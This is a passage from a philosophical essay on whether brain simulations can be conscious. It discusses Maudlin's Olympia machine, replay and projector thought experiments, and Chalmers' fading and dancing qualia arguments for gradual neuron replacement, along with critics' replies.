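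Every step now takes its inputs from the recording, so Finney calls the result "essentially a passive replay". Yet the only change was to replace each number with an identical one from the recording. He asks how that could make the difference between a conscious program and an unconscious one.

Harvey Newstrom, another member of the list, had doubted that a brain could ever repeat itself exactly, because signalling chemicals spread through liquid at random and because he thought creativity relies on randomness. Finney answered that this matters only if liquid or randomness is essential to consciousness, which people who believe computers can be conscious don't usually claim. A computer can repeat a run exactly if its operators also reset the starting number from which it generates its "random" numbers.

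Newstrom's more serious objection was that a brain whose every neuron is under outside control has become a "meat puppet", though he agreed that a brain that processes its inputs normally is conscious. Finney replied that the neurons still fire as before, and that he interrupts only the flow of information from each one to the next.

But that flow may be what matters. A student might work out a sum, check it against the answer sheet, and then copy the sheet's 10 onto the next line instead of her own. The number is the same, but it no longer comes from her working. If u had been 5, the sum would have come to 19, and the check in Finney's program would have failed and stopped the run. Without the check, the program would have carried on with 10. The answer to Finney's question is therefore that the numbers stay the same but what produces them changes. A functionalist who says this change would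 end an experience is pointing to a real difference, though that doesn't show that the experience would end.

### Pencil, paper and clockwork

In a related argument, someone works through a brain simulation by hand. If the right computation is enough for experience, then a person could produce a toothache by doing arithmetic with pencil and paper. Those who find this absurd conclude that the computation is not enough. The argument is similar to Block's nation, but with one person instead of a billion.

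One reply is that a wind-up mechanism that goes through the right sequence of states isn't conscious, because it could not have responded to different inputs. A brain is ready for many different inputs at every moment, with rapid feedback among its parts. According to this reply, someone calculating one step at a time can't reproduce this.

That seems right about the clockwork but not about the clerk, who applies the same rules when the input changes and gets a different result. The clerk can also handle feedback. In Kanai and Ma's pair of registers, each one affects the other, and anyone can follow them on paper by working out both new values from the old ones before moving to the next line. The clerk is far too slow to deal with the outside world, but a simulation with fixed input doesn't have to.

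The clockwork can also take two forms, a music box or a row of dominoes. In a music box, the pins on a turning drum produce all the notes, and no note produces the next, so Cassander's objection applies to it as it does to Zuboff's cartridges. But suppose someone lays out one domino for every neural firing in a minute of toothache, so that each domino is knocked over by the dominoes for the firings that caused its own. Every event in the row then has its proper cause, and Cassander can't object that a connection has been cut. Someone might still say that the dominoes feel nothing because they could not have fallen in any other pattern, but that argument relies on what would have happened in other circumstances rather than on what actually happened.

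## Maudlin's argument about unused machinery (1989)

The dominoes could only fall in one pattern. Maudlin argues that a computational theory of consciousness has to say this matters to whether there is pain now, though it isn't obvious why it should, and that this makes the theory untenable. He designs a machine in which nearly all the parts that make it the right kind of computer stay still while it runs, and asks what would happen to its experience if someone disconnected them.

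Maudlin doesn't expect readers to reject the machine for containing so much plumbing. He gives no weight to arguments that rely on a machine's materials seeming silly, because a toothache produced by pulses in neurons seems as mysterious to him as one produced by pulses of water. He treats speed the same way. He finds it very odd that a computer could have a toothache if it took one step every thousand years and spent 999 of those years in pieces, but he can't see how to turn that oddness into an objection.

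### Three claims that cannot all be true

Maudlin states his argument for Turing machines. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. Its transition table gives, for each combination of internal state and symbol, what to write in the cell, where to move and which state to enter next. For a toothache, the three claims are:

1. Sufficiency: running the right program on the right tape is enough for a toothache.
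2. Necessity: a machine can have a toothache only if it is performing some nontrivial computation.
3. Supervenience: whether a system has a toothache at a given time depends only on the physical activity going on in it at that time.

The first two claims are part of a computational theory. The third is the supervenience thesis, which Maudlin thinks almost everyone who studies the brain accepts. Toothaches start and stop at particular times, and stimulating part of the brain can cause a pain at that moment, so it is natural to think that an experience depends only on what the brain is doing at the time.

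### Klara and Olympia

Klara is any machine that runs the toothache program in the normal way. Maudlin imagines it as clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough means 1 and an empty one means 0. Klara reads a trough by lowering a float into it and writes by filling or draining it.

The troughs can stand in any order if Klara has a map of where each one is. Two troughs joined by a pipe can serve as a single cell, because filling or draining one also fills or drains the other. So Maudlin can pick one run and lay out the troughs in the order Klara visits them, adding a connected trough whenever Klara returns to an earlier cell. On that run, Klara moves along the row from left to right.

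*Re: Implementation*, a message in a mailing-list discussion of Maudlin's paper, gives a small example. A machine with two tape cells, L0 and L1, computes NAND, which is 0 when both inputs are 1 and is otherwise 1. It leaves the answer in L0 and a 0 in L1. If L0 starts at 0 and L1 at 1, the machine moves right, writes 0 in L1, moves left, writes 1 in L0 and stops. It goes through five states, so the rearranged tape has five troughs.

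| Trough | Tape cell | Water on arrival | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | L0 | Empty | None |
| T1 | L1 | Full | Drain |
| T2 | L1 | Empty | None |
| T3 | L0 | Empty | Fill |
| T4 | L0 | Full | None |

T2 is empty on arrival because a pipe connects it to T1, and T4 is full because a pipe connects it to T3.

Olympia makes the same changes with far less activity. Its armature, a moving arm with a hose, travels along the row. At T1 the armature hits a rod that pulls out the plug. Water from the hose runs into T3, while barriers keep it out of the other troughs. At the end, L0 holds 1 and L1 holds 0, as they should.

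But the armature would do the same whatever was in the troughs. If both cells started at 1, the answer should be 0, but the armature would still leave a 1. It replays one run of Klara, much as the device with the stored list replayed one run of the three cells. By the necessity claim, the armature has no toothache, even if it replays a run of the toothache program.

Maudlin then adds the missing machinery. In each trough, a latch holds a float at the height the water should have when the armature arrives. The armature releases the latch as it passes. On the recorded run, the water is at the expected height, so the float stays where it is. If the water is at the wrong height, the float rises or falls and pulls a chain, which removes a block of wood from the gears of a copy of Klara. The copy is already in exactly the state the program would have reached by then, so it takes over, and another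 chain stops the armature.

The NAND example needs five copies of Klara, one for each trough. Maudlin adds another to carry on after the last trough, but the run in this example ends at that trough. If both cells start at 1, the float in T0 rises and the first copy of Klara works out the right answer. Olympia now gives the right result for every tape. Maudlin defines Olympia's state as the state of whichever copy is running or, if none is, the state that Klara was in when it visited the trough under the armature. By that definition, Olympia also goes through the right states for every tape, so Maudlin concludes that it runs the program.

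Scurfield (2005), in *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*, simplifies the design by replacing the copies of Klara with more armatures, each ready for a different course the run might have taken. This weakens the argument because Olympia would consist entirely of recordings, like the library of lists described earlier, and many functionalists already have a reason to say that such a library doesn't run the program. In Maudlin's version, a machine that really computes is on standby at every step.

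Maudlin also requires changes of state to be real physical changes. A rock on a table doesn't change state at noon just because it goes from being "on the table before noon" to being "on the table after noon". Some philosophers have argued that any sufficiently complex object runs every program, but Klein, in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* (2018), points out that Maudlin doesn't need this claim. Maudlin assumes that requiring the right counterfactuals is enough to exclude such cases, and still raises a problem for computational theories.

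### Disconnecting the idle copies

Olympia now replays a run of the toothache program with all the copies of Klara attached. It is running the program on the right tape, so by the sufficiency claim it has a toothache. If someone unhooks the chains and runs Olympia again, only the armature is left to do any computing, so by the necessity claim it has no toothache. Yet the same things happen in both runs: the armature moves along, the water rises and falls, and the floats stay still. By the supervenience claim, Olympia must therefore have a toothache in both runs or in neither.

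A computationalist who accepts the first two claims has to say that attaching the copies of Klara gives the armature a toothache, because without them Olympia isn't running the program. But the copies do nothing in the first run. Their gears hang without touching, and their chains are slack. It is hard to see how they could give the armature a toothache when they have no effect on it.

To avoid the objection that removing a solar system's worth of clockwork must change something else, Maudlin leaves it all in place and hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, where it touches nothing. If a float ever released a copy, its gears would jam, so Olympia no longer runs the program and the toothache should end. In another version, the chains rust over many runs until they are too weak to pull out the blocks. From then on, according to the computationalist, Olympia feels nothing.

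The pieces of metal also undermine the suggestion that idle parts can matter as long as they are connected to the working ones. The metal isn't connected to anything, yet it is enough to stop Olympia from running the program.

A computationalist could reply that the physical activity must differ between the two runs, since what would have happened under other conditions differs. Maudlin answers with the example of a pinball game, in which a ball that always starts from the same place at the same speed always follows the same path. Removing pins that this ball never touches changes where other balls would go, but not where this one goes, and a physicist would explain its path in the same way with or without those pins. This seems right. One can define "activity" to include what would have happened, but then the supervenience claim is no longer about what is happening at the time.

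He then applies the point to brains by imagining two perfect scans of a person's brain that show the same neurons firing in the same pattern. Between the scans, somebody cut a connection that wasn't in use during either. Researchers conclude from the scans that the person had the same experience both times, but the computationalist has to allow that the person may have been conscious only the first time.

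Maudlin gives up the claim that running the right program is sufficient for consciousness. He thinks it may still be necessary, but that the activity must also have the right causes and effects. His argument shows at most that if an ordinary brain simulation feels something, running the program can't be the whole reason. It doesn't show that the simulation would feel nothing, since such a simulation computes each state from the previous one. Maudlin also doesn't deny that a brain made of silicon or water pipes could be conscious.

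Maudlin's argument goes further than Zuboff's story. He notes that a computationalist can reject Zuboff's cartridges because they stop one neuron's firing from depending on another's. Olympia keeps all the required dependence, but only in parts that never move.

### Marchal's film

According to Scurfield, Bruno Marchal reached a related argument independently in 1988. As Standish describes it in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016), an artificial brain consists of units in a glass plate that signal to one another with light. Someone films it during a conscious episode, then cuts some of the links between units and projects the film onto the plate, so that the units light up as if the links were still there.

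The plate now has no effect on what happens, so Marchal removes it and leaves the film running. The light passing through the film does nothing either, so he turns off the lamp. This leaves only a strip of film moving through a dark projector. Since motion is relative, this is equivalent to a still film with an observer moving past it. If the experience depended only on physical activity, it would occur when someone walked past the film and stop when they stood still.

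That is absurd, but one can object to two earlier steps. The first is cutting the links and replacing the signals with projected light. Bert's cartridges do the same thing in Zuboff's story, and anyone who objected to them can object to this step too. The second is removing the plate, because Marchal also removes all the units that were lighting up. The supervenience claim is that the same activity gives the same experience, not that activity stops mattering when it has no further effects.

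Marchal keeps the computational theory and gives up the idea that experience depends on physical activity. He holds that matter is not basic and that the physical world we observe comes from computations, considered as purely mathematical objects. Few people will find this easier to accept than Maudlin's conclusion. Marchal's view also changes the original question, since building a simulation would no longer bring the experience into existence.

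### Muhlestein's projector

Muhlestein (2013), in *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness*, borrows the idea of projection from Marchal but leaves the links intact. He imagines an exact simulation of a man called Woody running on a huge grid of cells, each with a light that is on or off. At each step, a cell's light turns on or stays on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, stays as it was if exactly two are on, and is off otherwise. These are the rules of Conway's Game of Life, which can carry out any computation on a large enough grid.

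The experimenters ask Woody whether he is conscious and whether he smells anything, while supplying inputs that correspond to the smell of roses. He says he is conscious and smells a lovely rose. They film the lights. Then they reset the grid and run it again with the same input while projecting the film onto the cells, so every cell that comes on also has projected light falling on it.

The projection doesn't change which cells come on. But if a cell stayed off when the film showed it on, its neighbours would still detect the projector's light and treat the cell as on. While the projector is on, Woody's computation would therefore soon go wrong with a different input, even though every cell would still be detecting light and applying its rule.

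Muhlestein keeps the total brightness the same, because a critic might object that the projector's extra light changes the physical activity. Without the projector, each lit cell gives off four times the light that its neighbours need to detect it. With the projector, the cell and the projector each supply twice the amount needed, so either would be enough alone.

Half of the light now comes from a recording, so the activity in the two runs still isn't quite the same, and the supervenience claim doesn't strictly require them to have the same experience. Muhlestein admits the two systems differ physically, but says a computationalist can't appeal to just any physical difference. Running the grid at half speed, for example, would also be a physical difference.

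He avoids this problem by leaving the projector on and adding a device that monitors the input and will switch the projector off if anything changes. Woody can now respond correctly to any input again. On the original input, the device only monitors, and the cells and the light are exactly as they were before. Yet anyone who thinks that Woody lost consciousness because he couldn't handle other inputs has to say that the device restores it. The experimenters could even replace the device with a promise to turn off the projector before changing the input, and on the same view Woody would then be conscious only if they would keep that promise.

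(Gidon, Aru and Larkum later made a similar point with a voltage clamp that does nothing to the neurons it controls.)

This is a strong argument against making experience depend on how the whole system would handle other inputs. Muhlestein also uses it against computational theories in general. He says that a computationalist who gives up this requirement must accept that Olympia's bare armature is conscious, along with many other trivial machines. That doesn't follow, because light from each cell in the grid still helps to cause what its neighbours do, as two people can both help to push a car that either could have pushed alone, while the armature doesn't respond to the troughs at all. Someone can therefore reasonably say that Woody is conscious with the projector on and that the armature never is.

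Muhlestein mentions other versions that challenge this answer more. One could disconnect the cells' lights and let the projector supply all the signals, or gradually change how much of the light comes from each source. Once the cells contribute no light, they no longer affect one another, and the grid becomes another case of replay. Anyone who gives this answer must then accept that the experience fades or stops somewhere along the way, but that change would at least accompany a change in what causes what.

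### Hardcastle on multiplying by zero

Hardcastle replies to Maudlin in *Conscious Computations* (1993) by comparing Olympia to a machine that multiplies whole numbers, with the water level in each tank standing for a number. If one of the two numbers is always zero during a particular run, the machine only has to empty tanks. The parts that would multiply other numbers never move, but without them the machine wouldn't be running a multiplication program. She says Maudlin's reasoning would make a computational theory of multiplication impossible, which nobody believes.

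She thinks that Maudlin confuses a particular calculation with the program it belongs to. Multiplying 5 by 0 on one occasion depends only on what the machine does then, but running a multiplication program also depends on what the machine would do with other numbers. In the same way, having a toothache depends only on present activity, while being a conscious system depends on what would happen in other circumstances.

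Hardcastle therefore gives up the necessity claim. She accepts that Olympia's bare armature has the experience even though it computes something trivial, but adds that it isn't a conscious system. She also accepts that if the wind blew the leaves in her backyard into a pattern that mimicked her brain state on waking, the leaves would briefly have the corresponding experience.

This is consistent, but it gives computation very little role in experience. She says that having a particular experience is nothing more than producing the right output for the input. But a machine that takes in 2 and 2 and gives 4 might be adding them or multiplying them. If only the input and output on a given occasion matter, the process between them makes no difference to the experience, and most functionalists hold their view because they think that process does make a difference.

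The comparison with multiplication also has limits. Muhlestein objects that it assumes experience is a computation, which is the point in dispute. We readily accept that whether a machine was multiplying depends on what it would have done with other numbers, because we don't think anything further was happening inside it, but we do think something further happens when a person has a toothache.

### Making the working parts do the computing

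Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, denies that Olympia computes in the required sense. He argues that a system computes something from an input only if the input actively causes what the system does. The water in Olympia's troughs doesn't make the armature do anything. If Barnes is right, Olympia doesn't run the program even with every copy of Klara attached, and all three claims can be true.

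This view requires a stricter definition of running a program, under which it is not enough that a machine would go through the right states for every input. The stricter definition is worth accepting, because it was always strange to say that Olympia was computing something when the water had no effect on how the armature moved.

But it doesn't remove the problem of idle parts. The three-cell machine with a dead cell in place of C passes Barnes's test on the input 1,0,0,0, since the input still causes the activity, but it no longer implements the program. Maudlin's brain with the cut connection is a similar case. One could also redesign Olympia so that water at the right level in each trough pushed the armature on to the next, much as dialling the right numbers opens a combination lock. The input would then cause the activity, but Olympia would do hardly any more computing than before.

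Klein has a better answer to these cases. He holds that whether a system is running a program depends on the dispositions of the material active during the run. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way, such as salt's tendency to dissolve in water. Salt has this tendency because of its own structure and doesn't need any extra machinery nearby. On this account, a system can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them.

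If a dead cell replaces C, the three-cell machine still runs its program on the input 1,0,0,0, because A and B respond to what reaches them as they did before. But it fails on 1,1,0,0, where C has to come on. If an experience accompanied the first run, it would survive the replacement. Similarly, cutting an unused connection in a brain needn't affect what the person feels. Attaching copies of Klara doesn't turn the armature's movement into the right computation, because the armature has no tendency to respond to the water.

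This keeps the supervenience and necessity claims, and it keeps the sufficiency claim by changing what counts as running a program. Klein has to reject the definitions used by Chalmers and by Kanai and Ma, which require the right behaviour for every entry in the transition table. He also has to say how few inputs are enough. If one is enough, the row of dominoes from earlier may run the toothache program on that input, since each domino tends to fall when another hits it. He could reply that the program needs a part for each neuron that can fire repeatedly, whereas the row has a new domino for each firing. That seems reasonable, but he would have to explain why experience depends on this additional requirement.

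It is also less clear which parts of a real brain are idle. A neuron that doesn't fire may still receive signals that change its voltage. A dead neuron wouldn't fire either, but the activity inside it would be different. Klein could therefore count a non-firing neuron that receives signals as active and ignore one that receives none. Cell C in the toy machine is simpler because it is only ever on or off.

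In *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015), Klein adds that Olympia belongs with what Turing called oracle machines, which can get certain answers in one step from an outside source instead of working them out. Olympia similarly gets its steps from a record of Klara's run. Klein accepts that Olympia computes, but denies that it is the kind of machine computational theories are about, so its lack of experience wouldn't count against them.

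Barnes's and Klein's views are fairly close to Maudlin's. All three can say that a toothache requires the right causal activity, and that having idle copies of Klara nearby isn't enough. For Maudlin, accepting this requirement means giving up the computational theory, while Barnes and Klein treat it as part of what computing is. If they can state the requirement without mentioning neurons or silicon, it seems fair to keep calling the theory computational.

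### Letting unused parts matter

The remaining option is to reject the supervenience claim. In a 1999 post in the same mailing-list discussion, also called *Re: Implementation*, Christopher Maloney argued that one must look at a whole physical system, including the parts that do nothing during a particular run, to tell which program it is running. The pieces of metal between Klara's gears change what Olympia would do, so they change the program. If experience depends on the program, they can change the experience too.

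Maloney is right that Maudlin can't use the supervenience claim to refute someone who rejects it. He also complains that Maudlin builds a record of one run into the machine, which he thinks is much the same trick as saying that a rock changes state at noon. That complaint is less fair, because a rock on a table doesn't change, whereas the armature moves from place to place and the copies of Klara would actually take over.

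This reply keeps the first two claims and the ordinary definition of implementation, but anyone who gives it must accept all the strange results. The toothache would end when an unused chain became too rusty to work. Two people with exactly the same neural activity would differ in whether they feel anything if one of them had a damaged connection that wasn't in use.

The defender also has to explain which unused abilities matter. Maloney points out that there is a continuous range between a program that can handle any input and one that breaks on every input except one. Requiring a system to handle everything would be too strict, because someone with a weak blood vessel that would burst if they had a fright is still conscious while they sit quietly reading. But if only some abilities matter, the defender needs a way to choose them other than just checking which systems seem conscious.

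This view is more plausible for intelligence than for pain. A student who has memorised the answers may write the same thing as one who understands the subject, and we tell them apart by asking what each would have written if the questions had been different. Maudlin accepts that intelligence depends more than pain does on what would have happened in other circumstances, but he still thinks it absurd that moving a piece of metal could turn an intelligent solution into a stupid one.

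Standish offers another way to let the unused parts matter. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, events that could have gone differently do go differently in other branches of the universe. In some of those branches the water is at the wrong level, a chain pulls, and a copy of Klara starts to run. Adding the pieces of metal therefore changes what happens in some branches. Standish can then say that experience depends on physical activity, if he counts the activity in every branch. But the interpretation is disputed, and even if it is true, the toothache in one branch would depend on gears turning in another, which have no effect on the armature here. That is no easier to explain than a toothache that depends on motionless gears.

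## Replacing neurons with chips one at a time (1980–1996)

Maudlin's argument is a reason to doubt that running the right program is enough to produce a toothache. In the best-known argument on the other side, a living person's brain is changed so gradually that it is hard to say when experience could stop. If the argument works, it also gives functionalists a reason to think that a simulation reproduces experience, as it does chess but not digestion.

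### Pylyshyn's chips and Moravec's surgeon

In a short reply to Searle in 1980, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined someone replacing more and more of the cells in your brain with chips, each programmed to respond to its inputs just as the old cell did. He thought that, on Searle's view, you would probably go on speaking exactly as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Your words would just be noises that circuits caused you to make. He found this view astonishing.

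His example is about meaning, not experience, and it isn't quite fair to Searle. Searle can reply that your words might keep their meaning, provided the chips had the right causal powers as well as the right program.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon moving a conscious patient's mind into a computer. The surgeon scans a thin layer of the brain, writes a program that simulates it, and gives the patient a button. While the patient holds the button down, electrodes feed the program's signals to the rest of the brain in place of the layer's own signals. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer, and repeats the process with the next layer until the skull is empty.

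If the program sends the right signals, the rest of the brain will do what it would have done anyway, so the patient will tell the surgeon that everything seems normal whether or not the experience has changed. Using the button to show that nothing is missing therefore requires a further argument that an experience couldn't change without the patient noticing.

### What counts as the same organisation

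Chalmers (1995) tried to provide that argument in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He defended the principle of organisational invariance, according to which any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system, at a fine enough grain, has exactly the same kind of experience.

A system's functional organisation is the way each part's next state, and the system's outputs, depend on earlier states and inputs. This is essentially the causal structure that a machine needs to implement a program, by Chalmers's standard. A description of this organisation is detailed enough if it determines everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks a description at the level of neurons is probably detailed enough for a brain. The two systems being compared must also be in corresponding states at the time, since otherwise his sleeping twin would share his organisation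 without sharing his experience.

He proposes the principle as a law of nature. He accepts that a functional copy with no experience may be logically possible, but argues that it could not exist under our natural laws. The principle therefore doesn't reduce experience to functional organisation, and a dualist can accept it. It also doesn't explain why brains are conscious. Given that they are, it implies that chips, water pipes or a whole population with the same organisation would be conscious too.

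### Fading experience

Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, with a headache, watching players in bright red and yellow. His argument that a silicon copy of him would have some experience goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a silicon copy has the same fine-grained organisation as a conscious person but has no experience.
2. There could then be a series of systems between the two, each with one more chip and one fewer neuron than the last, and all with the same organisation.
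3. Along this series, experience either vanishes suddenly or fades gradually.
4. If it vanishes suddenly, replacing a single neuron eliminates a whole field of vivid experience. No known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like this.
5. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series has faint experiences but judges that they are vivid, although nothing is wrong with that person's reasoning.
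6. Both outcomes are very implausible.
7. So the silicon copy very probably has experience.

Chalmers calls the person in the middle Joe. Joe praises the bright uniforms but sees only "tepid pink". He complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble, and his headache is the mildest twinge. Yet he can tell shades of red apart as well as ever. Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but they become less able to respond and don't usually insist that they are wide awake.

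Chalmers's argument doesn't assume that replacing one neuron can never make a difference. It therefore differs from the argument that a single grain of sand is a heap because removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. Chalmers allows that experience might fade by small steps, and objects only that Joe would then be wrong about his own experience while still reasoning normally. An objection to this argument is that some blind people are similarly mistaken and sincerely insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these people's reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe reasons as well as the original person did.

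Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, objects to step 3. He suggests that, in the middle of the series, it might be indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, and definite that he has no other experience. Experience would then neither vanish at a particular neuron nor fade to pink. This could be so if an experience is a pattern of activity spread across a brain. The pattern stays the same as the chips go in, but it gets less and less clear that what has the pattern is still a brain. (This differs from Bostrom's suggestion that the amount of experience falls while its quality stays the same.)

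Mogensen identifies a possibility that Chalmers leaves out, but it is hard to accept, because most people think that Joe's head either hurts, at least a little, or doesn't. The reply also works only if experience depends on activity across the whole brain. If colour depended on one small area and sound on another, a surgeon could replace only the area for colour. Joe would then definitely still hear the crowd and definitely see no colours, while insisting that he saw them.

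### Searle's shrinking experience

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagined a patient who is aware that her experience is shrinking as the chips go in, though her behaviour stays the same. When doctors hold up a red object and ask what she sees, she wants to cry out that she is going blind, but she hears her own voice say, outside her control, that she sees a red object.

Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could account for these new thoughts. The remaining neurons are firing just as they would if the patient were happily watching the game, so nothing in them corresponds to panic. The chips can't be producing the panic either, since Searle supposes that they don't produce experience.

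This is a good reply, especially to Searle, who thinks that neurobiological processes cause our thoughts. The processes in the remaining neurons haven't changed, so on his view it is hard to see what would cause the horrified thoughts. He could drop the claim that the patient panics and say that experience shrinks without the patient realising. But then the patient is in the same position as Joe, and Searle has to accept that someone could be that wrong about their own experience.

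Searle also suggests that the chips might leave the patient paralysed. In that case the chips haven't reproduced the brain's organisation, so the principle doesn't apply.

### Dancing experience

The fading argument doesn't show that the copy would have the same kind of experience as the original. Perhaps the copy sees blue where the person sees red, and those in between see intermediate colours. If they can still see all the differences between shades, none of them need be wrong about how vivid or varied their experience is. Chalmers therefore gives a second argument:

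1. Suppose a person sees red, and a silicon copy with the same organisation sees blue.
2. Consider the systems with 10 percent of the brain replaced, 20 percent, and so on. Ten unnoticeable changes can't lead from red to blue, so somewhere in the series there are two neighbours, Ann and Bill, whose experiences differ noticeably.
3. Ann and Bill differ in no more than a tenth of their parts. Engineers put a copy of Bill's version of those parts in Ann's head, with a switch that determines which version the rest of her brain uses.
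4. When someone flips the switch, Ann becomes like Bill in every way that matters, so her experience changes, say from red to blue.
5. Her organisation stays the same, so she doesn't judge that anything has changed, even if someone flips the switch back and forth and the colours "dance" in front of her.
6. It is extremely implausible that a rational person paying full attention could fail to notice this.
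7. So systems with the same organisation have the same kind of experience.

The switch replaces only a tenth of the brain because replacing half might create a new person, who wouldn't be expected to notice a change. Chalmers admits that the argument leaves room for very slight differences in experience, such as between dark red and a slightly darker red. It also leaves open whether a copy that runs at a different speed, or has a different history, could have different experiences. He thinks it would be odd if speed or history mattered when nothing else about the copy did.

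He also uses the switch to strengthen the fading argument. If a copy had no experience, Ann's experience could jump between vivid and dim without her noticing. In 1995 he thought the switch argument was the more convincing of the two, but Mogensen reports that he later came to prefer the fading argument.

### Whether the switch assumes its conclusion

Anyone who thinks that experience depends partly on what the brain is made of can object that step 6 rules out their view from the start. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that if the front of the brain gets exactly the same signals as before, it isn't absurd to think that introspection would miss a real change in experience. One reader correctly replied that Chalmers called this very implausible, not contradictory, but Chalmers still needs a reason to find it implausible.

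Chalmers relies on the premise that people notice large changes in their experience. They do in ordinary cases, but in those cases the brain's processing of information changes too, as when you look from a tomato to a blueberry. The evidence therefore equally supports the claim that people notice only the changes that affect their brain's processing. The two claims disagree only about unusual cases like the switch. Chalmers isn't exactly assuming his conclusion, but people who reject it have little reason to accept his premise.

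Carrying out the experiment wouldn't help settle the question. Chalmers predicts that he would report a constant red, and says this evidence would be hard to dispute. But his opponents predict the same report, because his functional organisation would be the same whether or not his experience changed.

He has a better argument. Our brains replace their molecules all the time, so if experience could change without our noticing, ours might be changing now. This is a problem for people who think the brain's material matters but won't say which of its properties matter. Someone who thinks that experience depends on, say, ions crossing cell membranes can reply that new molecules of the same kind preserve this process, whereas silicon chips would not. They still have to accept that Ann could fail to notice a dramatic change in her own experience, which counts against their view.

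According to Mogensen, Block objected in 2023 that Joe's introspection is failing completely, which sounds like a malfunction. Chalmers says that nothing is malfunctioning because Joe's organisation matches a healthy person's, but this assumes that only organisation determines whether something is malfunctioning. Mogensen agrees that this is a weakness, though he suspects that someone could repair the argument because there is obviously something bizarre about Joe. People who doubt that the silicon copy is conscious already reject its report of a headache, so they need a reason to trust Joe's reports. Chalmers's reason is that Joe is conscious and rational, while the copy may have no conscious subject who could be mistaken.

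### Whether anything but a neuron can do a neuron's job

Both arguments use chips that do everything the original neurons did. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that such a chip may be impossible. Besides sending electrical pulses, neurons respond to nitric oxide, which diffuses through the tissue, and to signals from astrocytes, cells that help regulate the connections between neurons. A single branch of a neuron can release chemicals locally without affecting the cell body. A neuron's activity also changes how it will respond later, so a chip would have to change in the same way.

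A device that did all this at the right speed and in the right space might have to be very much like a neuron. Cao compares this with the brain's colour. Being greyish pink has no function, but there may still be no way to build a green object that works exactly as a brain does. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta agrees, saying in a passage quoted in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* that a perfect equivalent of a neuron would have to be "something more like a duplicate", well beyond Chalmers's electronics. The forum post *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* adds that neurons also affect one another through the brain's electric field.

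Existing artificial neurons do much less than this. In 1991, Mahowald and Douglas built a circuit that responds to an electric current with the same pattern of pulses as a neuron from the cortex, but with voltages about ten times as large. *Artificial neurons may repair damaged cells and circuits* (Santora, 2020) describes a silicon chip a quarter the size of a postage stamp that works much like a live neuron. More recently, researchers connected an organic device to living cells that release dopamine, and the dopamine changed the strength of the connection. So artificial parts can respond to at least some of the brain's chemistry, but none of these devices comes close to replacing a neuron in every respect.

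Chalmers replies that his principle is conditional. It concerns what a functional copy would experience if one existed, so it could be true even if silicon copies are impossible. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with the principle. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, contrasts Cao's view with Block's. Cao thinks living material may be necessary because only it can do certain jobs, while Block thinks it contributes something to consciousness besides the jobs it does.

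Still, Cao's objection would weaken the argument for the principle. Chalmers needs a series of systems that the laws of nature allow, and if no working brain could be half neurons and half chips, Joe could not exist. Chalmers replies that gradual replacement is surely possible between some pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary for the principle to hold only for them. That seems reasonable, but the reply appeals to simplicity and no longer depends on how strange Joe would be.

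### From a brain of chips to one computer

In a brain made of chips, each chip is a separate object that sends signals to its neighbours. A simulation on a single ordinary computer would instead store numbers for each neuron in memory, and a processor would keep updating them. Chalmers (1996) argues in *The Conscious Mind* that the computer would still have the brain's functional organisation.

His direct argument is that each neuron has its own place in the computer's memory, where a voltage represents its state. When one simulated neuron makes another fire, the voltage for the first helps to cause the voltage for the second. The voltages therefore affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons.

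A computer could simulate the three-cell machine by giving A, B and C each a memory location. To find C's next state, the processor reads A and B, checks whether both are on, and stores the result in C's location. If someone switches A's location off, C stays off at the next step, as it would in the real machine.

Chalmers also extends the series of replacements, with tiny demons taking over from the neurons one at a time. Neighbouring demons then combine their jobs and record the states of their neurons on slips of paper, until a single demon rushes around the skull updating billions of slips. This is more or less Searle's Chinese room. If this system had no experience, someone like Joe would have to appear earlier in the series. The demon has the same job as a computer's processor. Chalmers says that it only passes influences from one slip to another and that its own mind is irrelevant.

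Chalmers is right that the slips and the memory locations affect one another, and by his definition the computer has the brain's organisation. But in the brain many neurons influence one another at the same time, whereas in a simple computer every influence passes through the same processor, and a stored value does nothing until the processor reads it. Chalmers's definition leaves out this difference because it covers only how each state depends on earlier ones. Someone who thinks that the route an influence takes matters to experience, as Tononi and Koch do, will therefore reject the definition as a guide to which systems are conscious. The demon would also be far too slow to work with normal neurons, so the switch experiment would require slowing down the rest of the brain.

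A computer also can't store a continuously varying quantity exactly, and in some systems tiny rounding errors grow into large differences. Chalmers replies that brains are noisy. If random fluctuations make any detail finer than one part in 10^10 unreliable, a simulation accurate to one part in 10^20 is precise enough. It might do something different from the brain on a particular day, but only something the brain might have done if the noise had been slightly different. This is a good reason to expect the simulation to have the brain's abilities, but it doesn't show that the simulation would have the same experience the brain had that day, because the two might go through different states.

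If Chalmers's arguments work, he can also answer Searle's example of digestion. Digestion depends on chemistry as well as functional organisation, but he thinks experience depends only on functional organisation, because he rejects what would otherwise have to be true of Joe and Ann.

But the switch argument may prove too much. Ann notices nothing because the new circuit sends the same signals to the rest of her brain, and a circuit that looked up its outputs in an enormous table could also send those signals. Pelczar uses a version of the argument to defend the view that experience depends only on a brain's inputs and outputs and how they are related, whatever goes on in between. Chalmers's principle is compatible with this view, because the principle is that the right organisation is enough for experience, not that it is necessary.

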